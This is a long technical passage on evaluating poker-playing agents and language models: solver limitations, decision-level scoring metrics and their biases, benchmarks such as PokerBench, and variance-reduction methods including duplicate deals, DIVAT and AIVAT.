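The usual simplification is abstraction, which is solving a smaller game and using its strategy in the real one. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted limit hold'em hands into ten groups per betting round by their strength and chance of improving. A player had to play every hand in a group the same way, which cut the number of information sets to 57 million. The strategy's exploitability within the smaller game was under 13 mbb/hand after 200 million iterations of CFR and 2.2 mbb/hand after 2 billion.

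Such figures are a poor guide to the real game, where an opponent can exploit distinctions that the groups erase. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a simple search for profitable counter-play to test leading programs built by abstraction. The best three programs in that year's computer poker competition had finished within 24 mbb/hand of one another. The programs that Lisý and Bowling tested could lose thousands of mbb/hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750.

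They attributed considerably more of the damage to grouping hands than to limiting bet sizes. An evaluator who solves a single flop can usually avoid grouping hands, because a modern computer can treat every hand separately, but she still has to limit the bet sizes.

A missing bet size limits what a solver's answer can show. In another of backnotprop's situations, a player has the best possible hand on the turn, with 22.5 big blinds in the pot and 89.5 left to bet. The solver checks every time, but its only other option is to go all-in for four times the pot. The result shows that checking is better than going all-in, but not whether a bet of half the pot would be better still. The solution also has no EV for a half-pot bet, so it gives no reference value for an agent that makes one.

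The effects also reach earlier betting rounds. A professional on the poker training site Tournament Poker Edge (2018) warned a user against giving the solver only the bet sizes the opponent had chosen. The opponent might have used other sizes with other hands, and removing a big bet on the river makes some hands less profitable to play on earlier rounds. The solver then changes the range of hands the opponent has on the river.

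Programs that use an abstraction also have to respond to bet sizes the abstraction leaves out, and they usually treat each one as the most similar size it includes. If Ben's strategy covers only one-chip bets and Anna bets two, he will call 67% of the time instead of 50%. She can profit by betting two chips with her kings and checking her jacks.

### Wrong ranges and unreached situations

Players often worry that a solver's advice fails against people who bet differently from the solver. In a discussion of his solver videos in *TPE Theory*, Brokos answers someone whose opponents never make oversized bets, so their ranges for ordinary bets must differ from the solver's. He says the solver's response to an ordinary bet is still valid, whatever the opponent's actual range. In a two-player game without rake, he is right in the sense that the opponent cannot gain by betting differently, although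 another response might win more from that opponent.

The guarantee covers the opponent's choices within the solved situation, but not the starting ranges, which the solver takes as given. If an evaluator begins at the flop and supplies equilibrium ranges, those ranges may be wrong for both players, especially if one is a language model that chooses its starting hands badly. The reference answer can then be poor advice in the game the agent played, even if it is exact for the game in the solver.

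A solver's strategy can also be unreliable in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. CFR weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's actions lead to the situation. If the opponent never takes an action needed to reach it, the weight is zero and the player's strategy there stops improving. The solver still outputs action frequencies for that situation, and they look the same as reliable ones.

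When a weak agent makes one strange bet early in a hand, all the later decisions can fall outside the part of the game that the solver worked out properly. Low exploitability doesn't rule this out. Schmid shows that a strategy can be a best response and still have positive regret in situations it never reaches. He therefore defines a stricter standard, the counterfactual best response, which has no regret in any situation.

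In an imperfect-information game, positions after the start have no unique value, even under perfect play. Bowling and colleagues point out that the usual idea of a "strongly solved" game, one with a solution for every position, is therefore not well defined for these games.

An evaluator can start a new solution at the unusual situation and state the ranges she assumes. She can also use PioSOLVER to fix a player's strategy at an earlier decision, which poker players call node locking, and solve the rest of the game around it. If she fixes the strange bet at the agent's actual frequency, the later ranges will be more realistic. But the result is no longer an equilibrium of the original game, and its EVs depend on her estimate of the agent's habits.

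### Close decisions

When two actions have almost the same EV, their frequencies can differ a lot between solutions while their values barely change. If Ben called 66% of the time instead of two thirds, Anna's bluff with the jack would earn 0.02 chips. Her best response would then be to bluff with every jack, but she would lose very little by bluffing less often.

Different algorithms can also converge to different equilibria. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, solved Kuhn poker with several algorithms. The first player bet a jack 6.8% of the time in the CFR+ solution and 18% of the time in the R-NaD solution.

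A critic should therefore look at EVs before frequencies, and treat two actions as tied if their EVs differ by less than the solution's likely error. Rounding the frequencies and measuring exploitability again can show how much their exact values matter. PioSOLVER has a rounding command that can, for example, round every frequency to the nearest quarter.

### Solving in advance or during play

Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, held in 2018, uses a strategy computed in advance with an abstraction of the game. GTO Wizard AI, the opponent in Provost and colleagues' benchmark, computes its strategy during the hand and can handle any bet or stack size. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands, around four times the rate at which strong professionals usually win.

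A strategy computed in advance gives instant answers, and every critic who uses it gets the same ones. Solving during play can account for the exact bets and cards, but it must finish within seconds. Programs like DeepStack save time by searching only part of the way ahead. Where the search stops, a neural network takes both players' ranges and estimates a value for each hand they might hold.

Computing a reference answer no longer requires a supercomputer. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li and Huang (2026) ran about 20 rounds of CFR a second on a desktop machine, in a part of no-limit hold'em with more than a billion possible histories. Given equal time, their program produced a strategy about one seventh as exploitable as that of an efficient open-source solver.

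Other recent work has moved CFR to graphics processors. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up. In *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) rewrote the algorithm as matrix operations and ran it up to 10,000 times faster than the versions in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library of games. Li and Huang object that this method cannot stop partway and use estimated values, and that it is still much slower than the best program on an ordinary processor. A speed-up depends heavily on the program it is measured against, so an evaluator learns more from the exploitability a solver reaches in the time available.

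That check also proves less when the solver uses estimated values. The cards and the pot determine each result exactly if the solver plays every line out to the end of the hand. But if it stops early and uses a network's estimates, a best response computed inside the same search relies on them too, so the solution can appear almost unexploitable even where the network's estimate for a hand is badly wrong.

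## Scoring single decisions against the solver's answer

Researchers score single decisions using both the action frequencies and the expected values (EVs) in a solver's answer, and an agent can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose a solver checks a certain hand 70% of the time and bets 3 big blinds the other 30%. Checking and betting are each worth 4.0 big blinds. Going all-in is worth −2.5, and the solver never does it. Three agents play this situation many times. Agent A always checks. Agent B checks 30% of the time and bets 3 big blinds the other 70%. Agent C checks 95% of the time and goes all-in the other 5%.

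The simplest score is top-action agreement, the share of an agent's choices that match the solver's most frequent action. A stricter version also requires the same bet size. A third score compares all the frequencies at once. Kingston and colleagues use the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all actions, of |agent's frequency − solver's frequency|

It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the agent and the solver share no actions. The fourth score is the average EV loss.

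| Score | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-action agreement | 100% | 30% | 95% |
| Agreement including bet size | 100% | 30% | 95% |
| Distance from the solver's frequencies | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average EV loss, in big blinds | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |

The first three scores all rank B last, although B loses no value against an equilibrium opponent. An opponent who noticed how often B bets might still exploit it. C is the only agent that loses value against an equilibrium opponent. It loses 4.0 + 2.5 = 6.5 big blinds each time it goes all-in, which it does 5% of the time, for an average loss of 0.325 big blinds. C's distance is no larger than A's because its all-ins replace checks that A makes too often.

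Bet size makes no difference here, since a check has no size. It would matter if the solver bet 70% of the time and checked 30%. An agent that always went all-in would then match the solver every time under a score that treats all bets as the same action, even though it would lose 6.5 big blinds a hand. Under the stricter score, which separates bets by size, the all-in would count as a mismatch, but so would a bet of 3.1 big blinds when the solver bets 3.

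EV loss is calculated as if the agent will play the rest of the hand as well as the solver does. A check is worth 4.0 only if that is true. If A checks and later folds a winning hand, the check still scores a loss of zero, and the evaluator has to count the mistake against the later decision.

### What a perfect player would score

A player who copied the solver exactly would score 70% for agreement, behind both A and C. The score rewards players who never mix.

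The maximum score is even lower when the answer key records the actions a player actually took. If two players independently mix two actions 70–30, their choices match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Maugin and Cazenave (2025) make this point in *SpinGPT* about their own test, which compared a language model's choices with 32,000 decisions one of them had made as a professional player. He sometimes played the same hand differently, so no model could have scored 100%.

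Maugin and Cazenave's model matched the professional's action and exact bet size 80% of the time, or 84% if bets within half a big blind counted as correct. It then lost heavily to the program Slumbot. The professional's hands came from short tournaments in which players start with 25 big blinds and going all-in is often right, and the model kept going all-in when it had 200 big blinds. When Maugin and Cazenave replaced every all-in with a smaller bet or raise, the model beat Slumbot by 13.4 bb/100 over 30,000 hands, with a margin of error of 12.9. The all-ins had caused the earlier loss, but a test made of short-stack hands could not reveal that problem.

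Agreement and value lost sometimes rank players the same way. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) scored five models on chess puzzles, and accuracy ranked them in the same order as median regret, the chess counterpart of EV loss. The study used the median because a missed checkmate or an illegal move could add 200,000 centipawns of regret, compared with 900 for losing a queen. Those penalties are a scoring convention, so limiting their influence can be justified. In poker the losses are real chips, and a median would hide them, as it does for C, whose median EV loss is zero.

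### PokerBench

*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) scores decisions by whether they agree with a solver's answers. It contains 11,000 situations from six-player no-limit hold'em, 1,000 before the flop and 10,000 after it. It is meant as a quick substitute for the matches of tens of thousands of hands that a developer would otherwise have to run after each round of training.

To select hands, Zhuang and colleagues allowed at most two raises before the flop. They sorted flops into 11 types and drew equally from each. One type has a single card ranked ten or higher and few ways to make a straight or flush. They kept only hands for which the solver chose one action more than half the time. They then balanced the set so that folding, calling, checking, and betting or raising were each the right answer equally often. Without this step, an agent that folded everything would have scored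 close to 90%.

These steps are sensible, but each makes the test less like the game. The 70–30 hand above would pass the filter, and PokerBench would mark B's bets as errors. A 50% threshold does not justify Zhuang and colleagues' claim that any near-equilibrium strategy must agree with their answers.

Because of the balancing, an agent that checks whenever it can and otherwise calls would be right in half of the situations, those where the answer is a check or a call. In Provost and colleagues' two-player benchmark, such an agent lost 241 bb/100, nearly four times as much as the agent that always folded. Of the five models that Zhuang and colleagues tested without extra training, only GPT-4 agreed with the solver more than half the time. It scored 65.5%, or 53.6% when the bet size also had to match.

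They then trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on a separate set of solved situations. The rate at which it matched the solver's action and bet size rose from 26% to 78%. To test whether such gains carry over to real play, they paired off three versions of the model, saved at different points in its training, for 50,000 hands per pair. The version with the higher score won every match, by 25 to 51 big blinds per 100 hands.

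This shows that PokerBench can track one model's progress. It is weaker evidence that PokerBench can compare different models. In the one match that tested this, the fully trained Llama lost to GPT-4 by 22 bb/100, despite scoring 25 points higher on PokerBench. GPT-4 may have won by luck, because the match lasted only 1,000 hands, a limit set by cost. Maugin and Cazenave's margin of error was 12.9 bb/100 after 30,000 hands, and would have been about 71 after 1,000.

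The hand records show that after the flop, GPT-4 often bet into the last preflop raiser, which equilibrium strategies seldom do. It made this bet in 15 of 60 chances and won all 15 hands. Llama's training data contained few such bets, because the situations were solved on the assumption that both players follow an equilibrium. A test built from equilibrium play likewise contains few of the situations that weak players create. Provost and colleagues similarly object that PokerBench's situations are handpicked and do not cover the full range that an agent will face.

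### One accuracy or several

A single percentage also doesn't show which decisions a model gets right. In 2026, Sattiraju's *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players* tested seven language models on all 11,000 situations.

| Model | Agreement | Agreement including bet size |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.599 | 0.526 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.593 | 0.539 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.515 | 0.467 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.491 | 0.372 |
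| Qwen3-235B | 0.478 | 0.396 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.438 | 0.382 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.270 | 0.265 |

Counting bet size swaps the top two models and drops Sonnet from fourth place to sixth. Splitting the situations by the solver's answer changes the order much more. Qwen2.5-7B, last overall, scores highest where the right answer is to call and lowest everywhere else. Sattiraju attributes this to indiscriminate calling. A model that always called would get all of the calling situations right and score 25% overall, close to Qwen2.5-7B's 27%.

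To guard against this, an evaluator can measure two rates for each action. For calling, these are how often the agent calls when calling is right, and how often calling is right when the agent calls. An agent that calls indiscriminately does well on the first rate but badly on the second. Maugin and Cazenave combine the two rates into one score per action and then average the scores.

Sattiraju also tested statistically whether poker skill on PokerBench is one ability or several. One statistical model gave each language model a single ability, and another gave it a separate ability for each of the four types of correct action. The four-ability model was much better at predicting answers left out of the fitting. But the single-ability model was a weak baseline, because it assigned the actual outcomes a (geometric) average probability of 41%, worse than a coin toss. The four-ability model assigned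 them 55%. Sattiraju also searched for extra abilities without specifying them in advance, and found no reliable ones.

Seven models are too few to settle the question, as Sattiraju acknowledges. The larger problem is that PokerBench does not publish EVs, so its scores cannot distinguish a model whose errors lose a hundredth of a big blind from one whose errors lose its whole stack.

### Thirty situations from one flop

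backnotprop's test of Jev in September 2026 covers far fewer situations but looks at some of them closely. Jev, made by the company TypeSafe, receives a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. The description included the pot odds and the rank of the player's hand, so Jev had no arithmetic to do.

On 30 random situations from one solved flop, Jev's preferred action matched the solver's 63% of the time. With a sample this small, the match rate across all situations on this flop could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 45% to 80%. The rate could fall outside that interval on a different flop or with different starting ranges.

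Jev did well on one simple call, giving it 94% to the solver's 96%. It did badly with a king-high straight, the best possible hand at that point. The solver always checks there, but Jev gave 62% to going all-in for four times the pot.

How bad that is depends on how someone uses Jev. If a program picks actions at random according to Jev's probabilities, it goes all-in 62% of the time, and its distance from the solver is 0.62. If it always takes the most likely action, the distance is 1, because Jev gave the all-in the highest probability in all sixteen runs. Neither distance measures how much money the mistake costs. The player has the best hand and wins the pot whenever the opponent folds, so the mistake is only that going all-in earns less than checking.

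backnotprop then changed the turn card from the jack of hearts to the jack of spades. Three spades were now showing, so any opponent with two more had a flush and beat the straight. Jev still preferred to go all-in. It did so even when the description included the opponent's cards and those were the ace and king of spades, a flush that nobody would fold. Asked whether its own hand was the better one, Jev gave a probability of 0.62 that it was. No solver is needed to mark that answer wrong, since revealing the opponent's cards removes the hidden information.

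Adding facts to the description one at a time showed where the trouble lay:

| Latest fact added | Jev's choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | All-in | 60% |
| The opponent's exact cards | All-in | 58% |
| Three cards of one suit are showing | All-in | 57% |
| The opponent has "Flush, Ace high" | Check | 58% |
| Both hands, named side by side | Check | 74% |
| The player is behind | Check | 78% |
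| No remaining card can help | Check | 88% |

Repeated runs of the same description differed by only a few points, so the larger jumps are not noise. Jev seems to have failed to recognise the flush from the cards, and it played sensibly once the description named the flush. An evaluator who had recorded only the all-in might have blamed Jev's judgment of risk. Stronger models also make such errors, though less often. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, mostly by getting wrong whether cards shared a suit.

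Jev's top action matched the solver's in the same 63% of situations under all five phrasings of the question, but verbs that implied a value judgment shifted its probabilities towards bigger bets. Top-action agreement doesn't measure such shifts unless they change the preferred action.

Other models can be more sensitive to changes in the prompt. Kingston and colleagues found that, with one version of their prompt, the language model OLMo completely ignored its card in Kuhn poker, while Mistral mostly responded to its card. With an earlier version, the two models' behavior was reversed.

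One flop is enough to show that Jev makes a particular error, but it provides almost no evidence of how often such errors occur in poker as a whole, or of whether Jev is better or worse than another model.

### Is it enough to pick an action the solver uses?

A more lenient score accepts any action in the solver's mix. A and B would then score 100% and C 95%, the same order as their EV losses. But weyxie objects in *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute* that this kind of score "tells very little", because "the mix is what matters".

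The objection holds for frequency mistakes, because an agent that always bet the 70–30 hand would also score 100%. It is overstated for EV mistakes, because the lenient score does penalize C's all-ins. However, the lenient score cannot distinguish an action outside the solver's mix that loses a lot of EV from one that loses very little.

In June 2026, weyxie tested three Claude models on small invented games based on river betting. The tests measured EV loss against an equilibrium opponent, loss against an opponent who adapts, and whether the model could find the best response to a fixed strategy. Without reasoning, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 all did poorly. With reasoning, Sonnet and Opus did well on all three measures, but Haiku did not. The stronger models came close to equilibrium even as the games became more complicated, and they improved when they had more time to think.

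The post is a set of quick notes without figures, so it supports the direction of these results but not their size. Part of it is supported by a larger study, *GENSTRAT*, in which Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had models play program-generated betting games and computed exact equilibria for 27 games. The frontier models earned the full equilibrium value, while weaker models lost to the equilibrium player. This rules out large EV mistakes by the frontier models in those games, but not frequency mistakes.

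Strong models still lose at full hold'em, which weyxie attributes to a lack of specialist knowledge and to confusing training data. The size of the game may be a simpler explanation. A model can work through a game with only a few possible hands from first principles, but hold'em has far too many for that. In Shadarevian and colleagues' tournament, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as wide on the eight hardest games as on the whole set.

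Small games can also give weak play a high score. Kingston and colleagues counted how often each model chose an action worth within 0.01 of the best one. In Kuhn poker, OLMo did so 83% of the time, ahead of Mistral (80%) and Qwen (78%), even though it ignored its card. Many decisions in Kuhn poker are ties between the two available actions. For example, Anna loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent by checking every card when she acts first.

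This is a good reason to report what a trivial agent would score. Kingston and colleagues did so for another of their measures, whether a model's action was a best response to its stated belief about the opponent's hidden cards or moves. Random actions were best responses half the time in Kuhn poker but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with more actions to choose from. OLMo's actions were best responses 52% of the time in Kuhn poker, only two percentage points above chance.

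### How many queries, and where to spend them

The scores need different amounts of data. If an evaluator asks an agent only once about the 70–30 hand, even a perfect copy of the solver will appear either to always check or to always bet. Its measured distance is 0.3 if it checks and 0.7 if it bets, which averages 0.42 because it checks 70% of the time. That is worse than A's 0.3, so measuring distance requires either many queries about the same situation or direct access to the agent's probabilities.

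EV loss has no such bias, because the loss from one observed action equals, on average, the agent's true average loss. An evaluator with a fixed budget can therefore query the agent once in each of many situations. Detecting a rare blunder still takes many queries in the same situation. Ten queries would miss C's all-in about 60% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 59.

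Repeating a question is pointless if the model is set to always give its most likely answer, as Sattiraju's models were. That setting also prevents a model from mixing, which means choosing randomly between actions in the same situation. Researchers should therefore test a model with the settings it will have in use.

To turn scores for single decisions into a figure for the whole game, the evaluator has to weight them:

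loss per hand = the sum, over all situations, of (how often the agent reaches it × the agent's average EV loss there)

If the EVs assume solver play for the rest of the hand, this total is exactly how much less the agent earns than equilibrium play would against the equilibrium opponent. Frequent small errors can lose more than rare large ones. An error of 0.02 big blinds in 80% of hands loses 1.6 bb/100, while a blunder of 6.5 big blinds in one hand out of 2,000 loses about 0.3 bb/100.

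Accuracy on a balanced test set, where each answer is correct equally often, can differ from accuracy in play. An agent that is right whenever it should fold and about half the time otherwise would score 62.5% on a balanced set with four possible answers, but 95% in a game where folding is right nine times in ten. PokerBench also appears to give its pre-flop situations extra weight. GPT-4's overall score of 53.6% is about midway between its 55.0% before the flop and 52.2% after it, so each pre-flop situation must count about ten times as much as a later one.

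Balancing the sample is still useful for finding weaknesses, as long as the evaluator weights each situation by how often it arises in the agent's own play before reporting an average. An evaluator who samples only hands from equilibrium play will miss situations that arise only from the agent's early mistakes.

Published answers are a further problem. According to Li and colleagues, language models learn from text that includes strategy books, forum discussions and solver output. Zhuang and colleagues publicly released PokerBench's questions and answers, along with 560,000 training situations, so a model trained since then may have seen them. The scores in Sattiraju's table are low enough that it seems unlikely the models memorised the answers wholesale, but a future model that scores 90% might have done so.

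An evaluator can check whether a model relies on a remembered answer by altering the situation. Swapping the suits throughout leaves the right answer unchanged. Changing the stacks or bet sizes may change it, so the evaluator has to solve the situation again. A model that relies on a remembered answer is likely to get at least one of these variants wrong.

Shadarevian and colleagues go further and generate new games. One uses eight cards and lets each player peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. At the end, it raises the score for pairs of jacks and lowers it for kings. A model cannot have memorised the solution to a game that did not exist when it was trained, but it can still apply general knowledge of betting and bluffing, which the test is meant to measure. The evaluator cannot look up the solution either, so they have to keep each new game small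 enough to solve.

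## Removing luck from match results

An evaluator who cannot solve a game can still have two agents play it and count the chips each wins. This result reflects every situation the agents reach, weighted by how often they reach it, and requires no reference answers. But it also depends on the luck of the cards, which in hold'em usually outweighs the difference in skill.

### How many hands a match needs

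Suppose an agent's result on one hand of no-limit hold'em has a standard deviation of 20 big blinds, meaning that results typically land about that far from their average. Suppose also that its true edge is 5 bb/100, roughly what a strong professional wins. Over n hands, the average result has a standard deviation of 20/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. At the usual 95% level, the margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. For that margin to be no larger than the edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand, the match needs

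n = (1.96 × 20 / 0.05)² ≈ 615,000 hands

Even this is optimistic, because in about half of such matches the measured edge would be below 5 bb/100 and fail the test. The agents would have to play about 1.25 million hands for the test to detect the edge four times out of five.

Matches of this length are expensive with language models. *PokerSkill* (Li et al.) puts the cost at $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, so 615,000 hands would cost between $43,000 and $185,000. Matches this long are close to impossible with human opponents. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid et al., 2017) describes a match in which the program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider that margin huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

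Billings and Kan showed how misleading chip counts can be with two limit hold'em programs, one that always calls and one that always raises. Neither ever folds, so every pot is the same size, the better hand wins it, and neither program has an advantage. Yet during one 10,000-hand stretch of a 100,000-hand match, one program won about 2,650 small bets by luck alone.

### Dealing the same cards twice

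Bridge tournaments reduce luck by having many pairs play the same deals and comparing each pair's score only with those of other pairs that held the same cards. In two-player poker, the agents can play every deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so that each gets the good cards once.

Replaying a deal with the sides swapped is easy with programs, because an evaluator can erase their memory between the two hands. People would recognise the cards, so the professionals who played against Claudico and Libratus competed in pairs, as Schmid describes. While one played a deal against the program in one room, the partner played the program's side of the same deal in another.

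Billings and Kan measured how much luck replaying removes. Two limit hold'em programs, PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, played 400,000 deals and then replayed them all with the seats swapped. PsOpti4 won by 0.112 small bets per hand, a very wide gap. The table gives the number of hands needed to detect a gap of that size at the 95% level, counting a replayed deal as two hands. It also includes results for DIVAT, their tool for filtering out luck by a different method from replaying.

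| Method | Hands needed |
|---|---|
| Counting chips | 7,260 |
| Replaying each deal | 1,740 |
| DIVAT | 1,200 |
| DIVAT and replaying together | 900 |

Replaying helps only until the players' actions diverge. If an agent folds in one seat and its opponent calls with the same cards in the other, the remaining cards affect only one of the two hands, and their luck no longer cancels out. In no-limit hold'em a single such hand can be worth a whole stack, which may be why Schmid calls the improvement modest. Programs that learn during a match pose another problem. Vexbot, an adaptive program that Billings and Kan tested, could become wildly aggressive or passive depending on the cards it had seen, so it could play very differently after the seats were exchanged.

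### Judging by the open cards

Before DIVAT, Billings and Kan tried an open-card standard called the Expected Value Assessment Tool (EVAT). It resembles the poker author David Sklansky's "Fundamental Theorem of Poker", the idea that players lose whenever they act differently than they would if they could see their opponents' cards. Billings and Kan consider this a useful rule of thumb but not a theorem.

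Under EVAT, Alfred would have checked the river instead of betting, then folded to Betty's straight, even though his pair of kings beat about 86% of the hands she could have held.

Such errors do not average out over a long match. When Anna bets and Ben has the queen, she has the king three times in four. With the cards face up, Ben would fold to a king and call a jack. Compared with that, calling a king costs him 1 chip and folding to a jack costs him 3. If he always calls, his average penalty is ¾ × 1 = ¾ of a chip, and if he always folds, it is ¼ × 3 = ¾. Any mixture of the two gives the same figure. Ben is therefore penalised an average of ¾ of a chip for this decision, although he cannot play it better. A player can improve an EVAT score by folding early to avoid close decisions, even when staying in would win money. Billings and Kan found this bias towards cautious players in their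 own tool.

Bridge players call analysis with all 52 cards visible "double dummy", after the dummy, the hand that the declarer's partner lays face up on the table. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) notes that professionals usually find the best line of play easily once they can see every card. Much of the skill in bridge is working out where the hidden cards are, and double-dummy analysis removes that part of the game.

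Double-dummy analysis therefore treats the declarer's guess about the missing queen as certain to be right. Ginsberg's *GIB* (2001) describes a bridge program with this flaw. GIB generates many deals consistent with the cards it has seen, solves each one double dummy, and chooses the play with the best average result. It rates a line of play that postpones a guess as though the guess will always be right, because the queen's position is known in each generated deal. For the same reason, it assigns no value to a play whose only purpose is to gather information.

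GIB still played its cards at about the level of a human expert. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020) scores bidding by double-dummy results and cites a world-class player's statistical study, which found these results close on average to those of experts. Both the declarer and the defenders gain from seeing all the cards, so some of the distortion probably cancels. Double-dummy scores can therefore be reasonable for comparing average results over many deals but unreliable for judging whether a declarer misplayed a particular queen.

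### DIVAT and the hand that Alfred lost

DIVAT, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool, uses the hidden cards to measure what the betting was worth. It uses a baseline, rather than the hidden cards, to decide how the players should have bet. The baseline is a simple and honest way to play each betting round.

The baseline ranks a player's hand from 0 to 1 against all the hands the opponent could hold, treating them as equally likely and ignoring earlier betting. On the flop and turn, a hand ranked above 0.58 is worth a bet, one above 0.825 a raise, and one above 0.93 a re-raise. The thresholds are slightly higher on the river. A player facing a river bet folds any hand ranked below

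bet ÷ (pot before the bet + bet)

so a bet of 2 into a pot of 8 makes the lowest fifth of hands fold. Before the river the calculation makes an allowance for cards to come. The baseline contains no bluffs or traps.

DIVAT then compares each player's equity after the actual betting with what it would have been after the baseline betting. Equity here is the player's chance of winning, given both hands, times the pot, minus the chips the player has put in. The table shows the calculation for Alfred, measured in small bets.

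| Round | Baseline | What happened | Alfred's chance of winning | Alfred's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | Betty calls, Alfred raises, Betty calls | Betty raises, Alfred re-raises, Betty calls | 60% | +0.21 |
| Flop | Alfred bets, Betty calls | Alfred checks, Betty bets, Alfred raises, Betty calls | 76% | +0.53 |
| Turn | Alfred bets, Betty folds | Alfred bets, Betty calls | 91% | +0.73 |
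| River | Alfred bets, Betty raises, Alfred calls | The same | 0% | 0 |

If Betty had folded on the turn, for example, Alfred would have won the 5 small bets she had already put in. When she called instead, the pot grew to 14, of which he had put in 7, and his equity became 10/11 × 14 − 7 = 5.73, which is 0.73 more than he would have won from a fold.

On the river, Alfred's hand was strong enough to bet but not to re-raise, so he played exactly as the baseline would and received no penalty. His DIVAT total for the hand is +1.46 small bets, even though he lost 11. A more careful version of DIVAT, which also plays out the betting on future rounds, gives +1.19.

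The baseline is a poor way to play poker, since an opponent could read a player's hand from every bet. DIVAT applies the same baseline to both players, which reduces the effect of this flaw. Billings and Kan compare the baseline to a crooked measuring stick, which can still show which of two objects is longer. When they made it looser, tighter, more aggressive or more cautious, the overall assessment of a match barely changed. In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (2006), Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues proved that the more careful version is unbiased, which means its average over many hands equals the players' true average winnings.

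DIVAT can change the estimate of a player's advantage in a match. In 2003 the professional Gautam Rao, playing as "thecount", beat the program PsOpti1 by 0.048 small bets per hand over 7,030 hands. DIVAT put his advantage at 0.011, less than a quarter of that. The margin of error also fell, from about 0.13 to 0.05, but it was still too large to show which player was better. Billings and Kan also interpret the curve of Rao's DIVAT score as showing that he learned from his opponent, but the same noise makes this interpretation uncertain.

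DIVAT was designed for two-player limit hold'em, and it requires a record of every card, including those in folded hands.

### Subtracting luck without changing the average

A more general approach starts from a standard statistical method called control variates. If an evaluator can measure some part of the luck in a result, and knows what that part averages over the long run, she can subtract the difference:

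adjusted result = result − (measured luck − its long-run average)

The measured luck averages zero, so subtracting it from match results does not change their average. The adjusted results vary less if the measured luck accounts for much of the variation in the original results.

Suppose a player is all-in with an 80% chance of winning a pot of 100 chips, half of which they put in. Their average result is 0.8 × 100 − 50 = +30. They gain 50 if they win, which is 20 better than average because of good luck, and lose 50 if they don't, which is 80 worse than average because of bad luck. Removing the luck credits them with +30 either way. The luck averages 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0.

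Here the evaluator knows exactly what each outcome is worth, since no betting remains. Earlier in a hand she has to estimate it, using a value function that assigns a number to each situation. After each card, she subtracts

value of the situation that arose − average value over all the cards that could have come

The value function can be wrong without biasing the result. Suppose it values winning the all-in at +40 and losing at −20, when the true figures are +50 and −50. These estimates average 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 20 = 28. A win is now adjusted to 50 − (40 − 28) = 38, and a loss to −50 − (−20 − 28) = −2. The average is still 0.8 × 38 − 0.2 × 2 = 30. The error only makes the adjustment remove less luck, leaving the two results 40 chips apart instead of identical, compared with 100 apart before adjustment.

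Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this adjustment is unbiased for any value function, and that every unbiased way of adjusting a result for known probabilities can be written in this form. The adjustment removes more variation when the values are more accurate.

DIVAT's values came from an expert's rules, and nobody had such rules for no-limit hold'em. In *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (2009), White and Bowling instead fitted a value function to records of past hands, using features such as hand strength and pot size. Their method, MIVAT, nearly matched DIVAT in limit hold'em. In no-limit hold'em, it cut the standard deviation from 42.3 to 32.4, which reduces the number of hands needed by about 40%. They trained it on 450,000 hands and measured these gains on 50,000 others.

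### AIVAT

MIVAT removes only the luck of the cards. Agents that randomise can also be lucky or unlucky in their own choices. For example, Anna may happen to bluff on the hands where Ben folds and check on those where he would have called. If an evaluator knows Anna's strategy, the evaluator can treat each of her choices as a chance event and correct for it in the same way.

Burch and colleagues introduced AIVAT, which corrects for the cards and for the choices of any player whose strategy is known. It also averages over the hands that this player could have held. Ben cannot see Anna's card, so he would have acted the same way whichever one she had. The evaluator can therefore use one observed hand to work out what would have happened with her other possible cards, and weight each result by how likely Anna was to hold that card and bet as she did.

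At equilibrium in the bluffing example, Anna bets every king and a third of her jacks, and Ben calls with his queen two thirds of the time.

| What happens | Probability | Anna's chips | Averaged over her cards | Also corrected for her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets the king, Ben calls | 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Bets the king, Ben folds | 1/6 | 2 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Bets the jack, Ben calls | 1/9 | −1 | 2 | 4/3 |
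| Bets the jack, Ben folds | 1/18 | 2 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Checks the jack | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 |

When Anna bets and Ben calls, she has the king three times in four, so the evaluator credits her with ¾ × 3 − ¼ × 1 = 2 chips whichever card she turns over. Anna bets two thirds of the time overall, so before she acts her position is worth ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 0 = 4/3 chips. The correction for her choice subtracts 2 − 4/3 = 2/3 when she bets and adds 4/3 when she checks. Every hand then gives 4/3, her true average, so a single hand would be enough to measure it.

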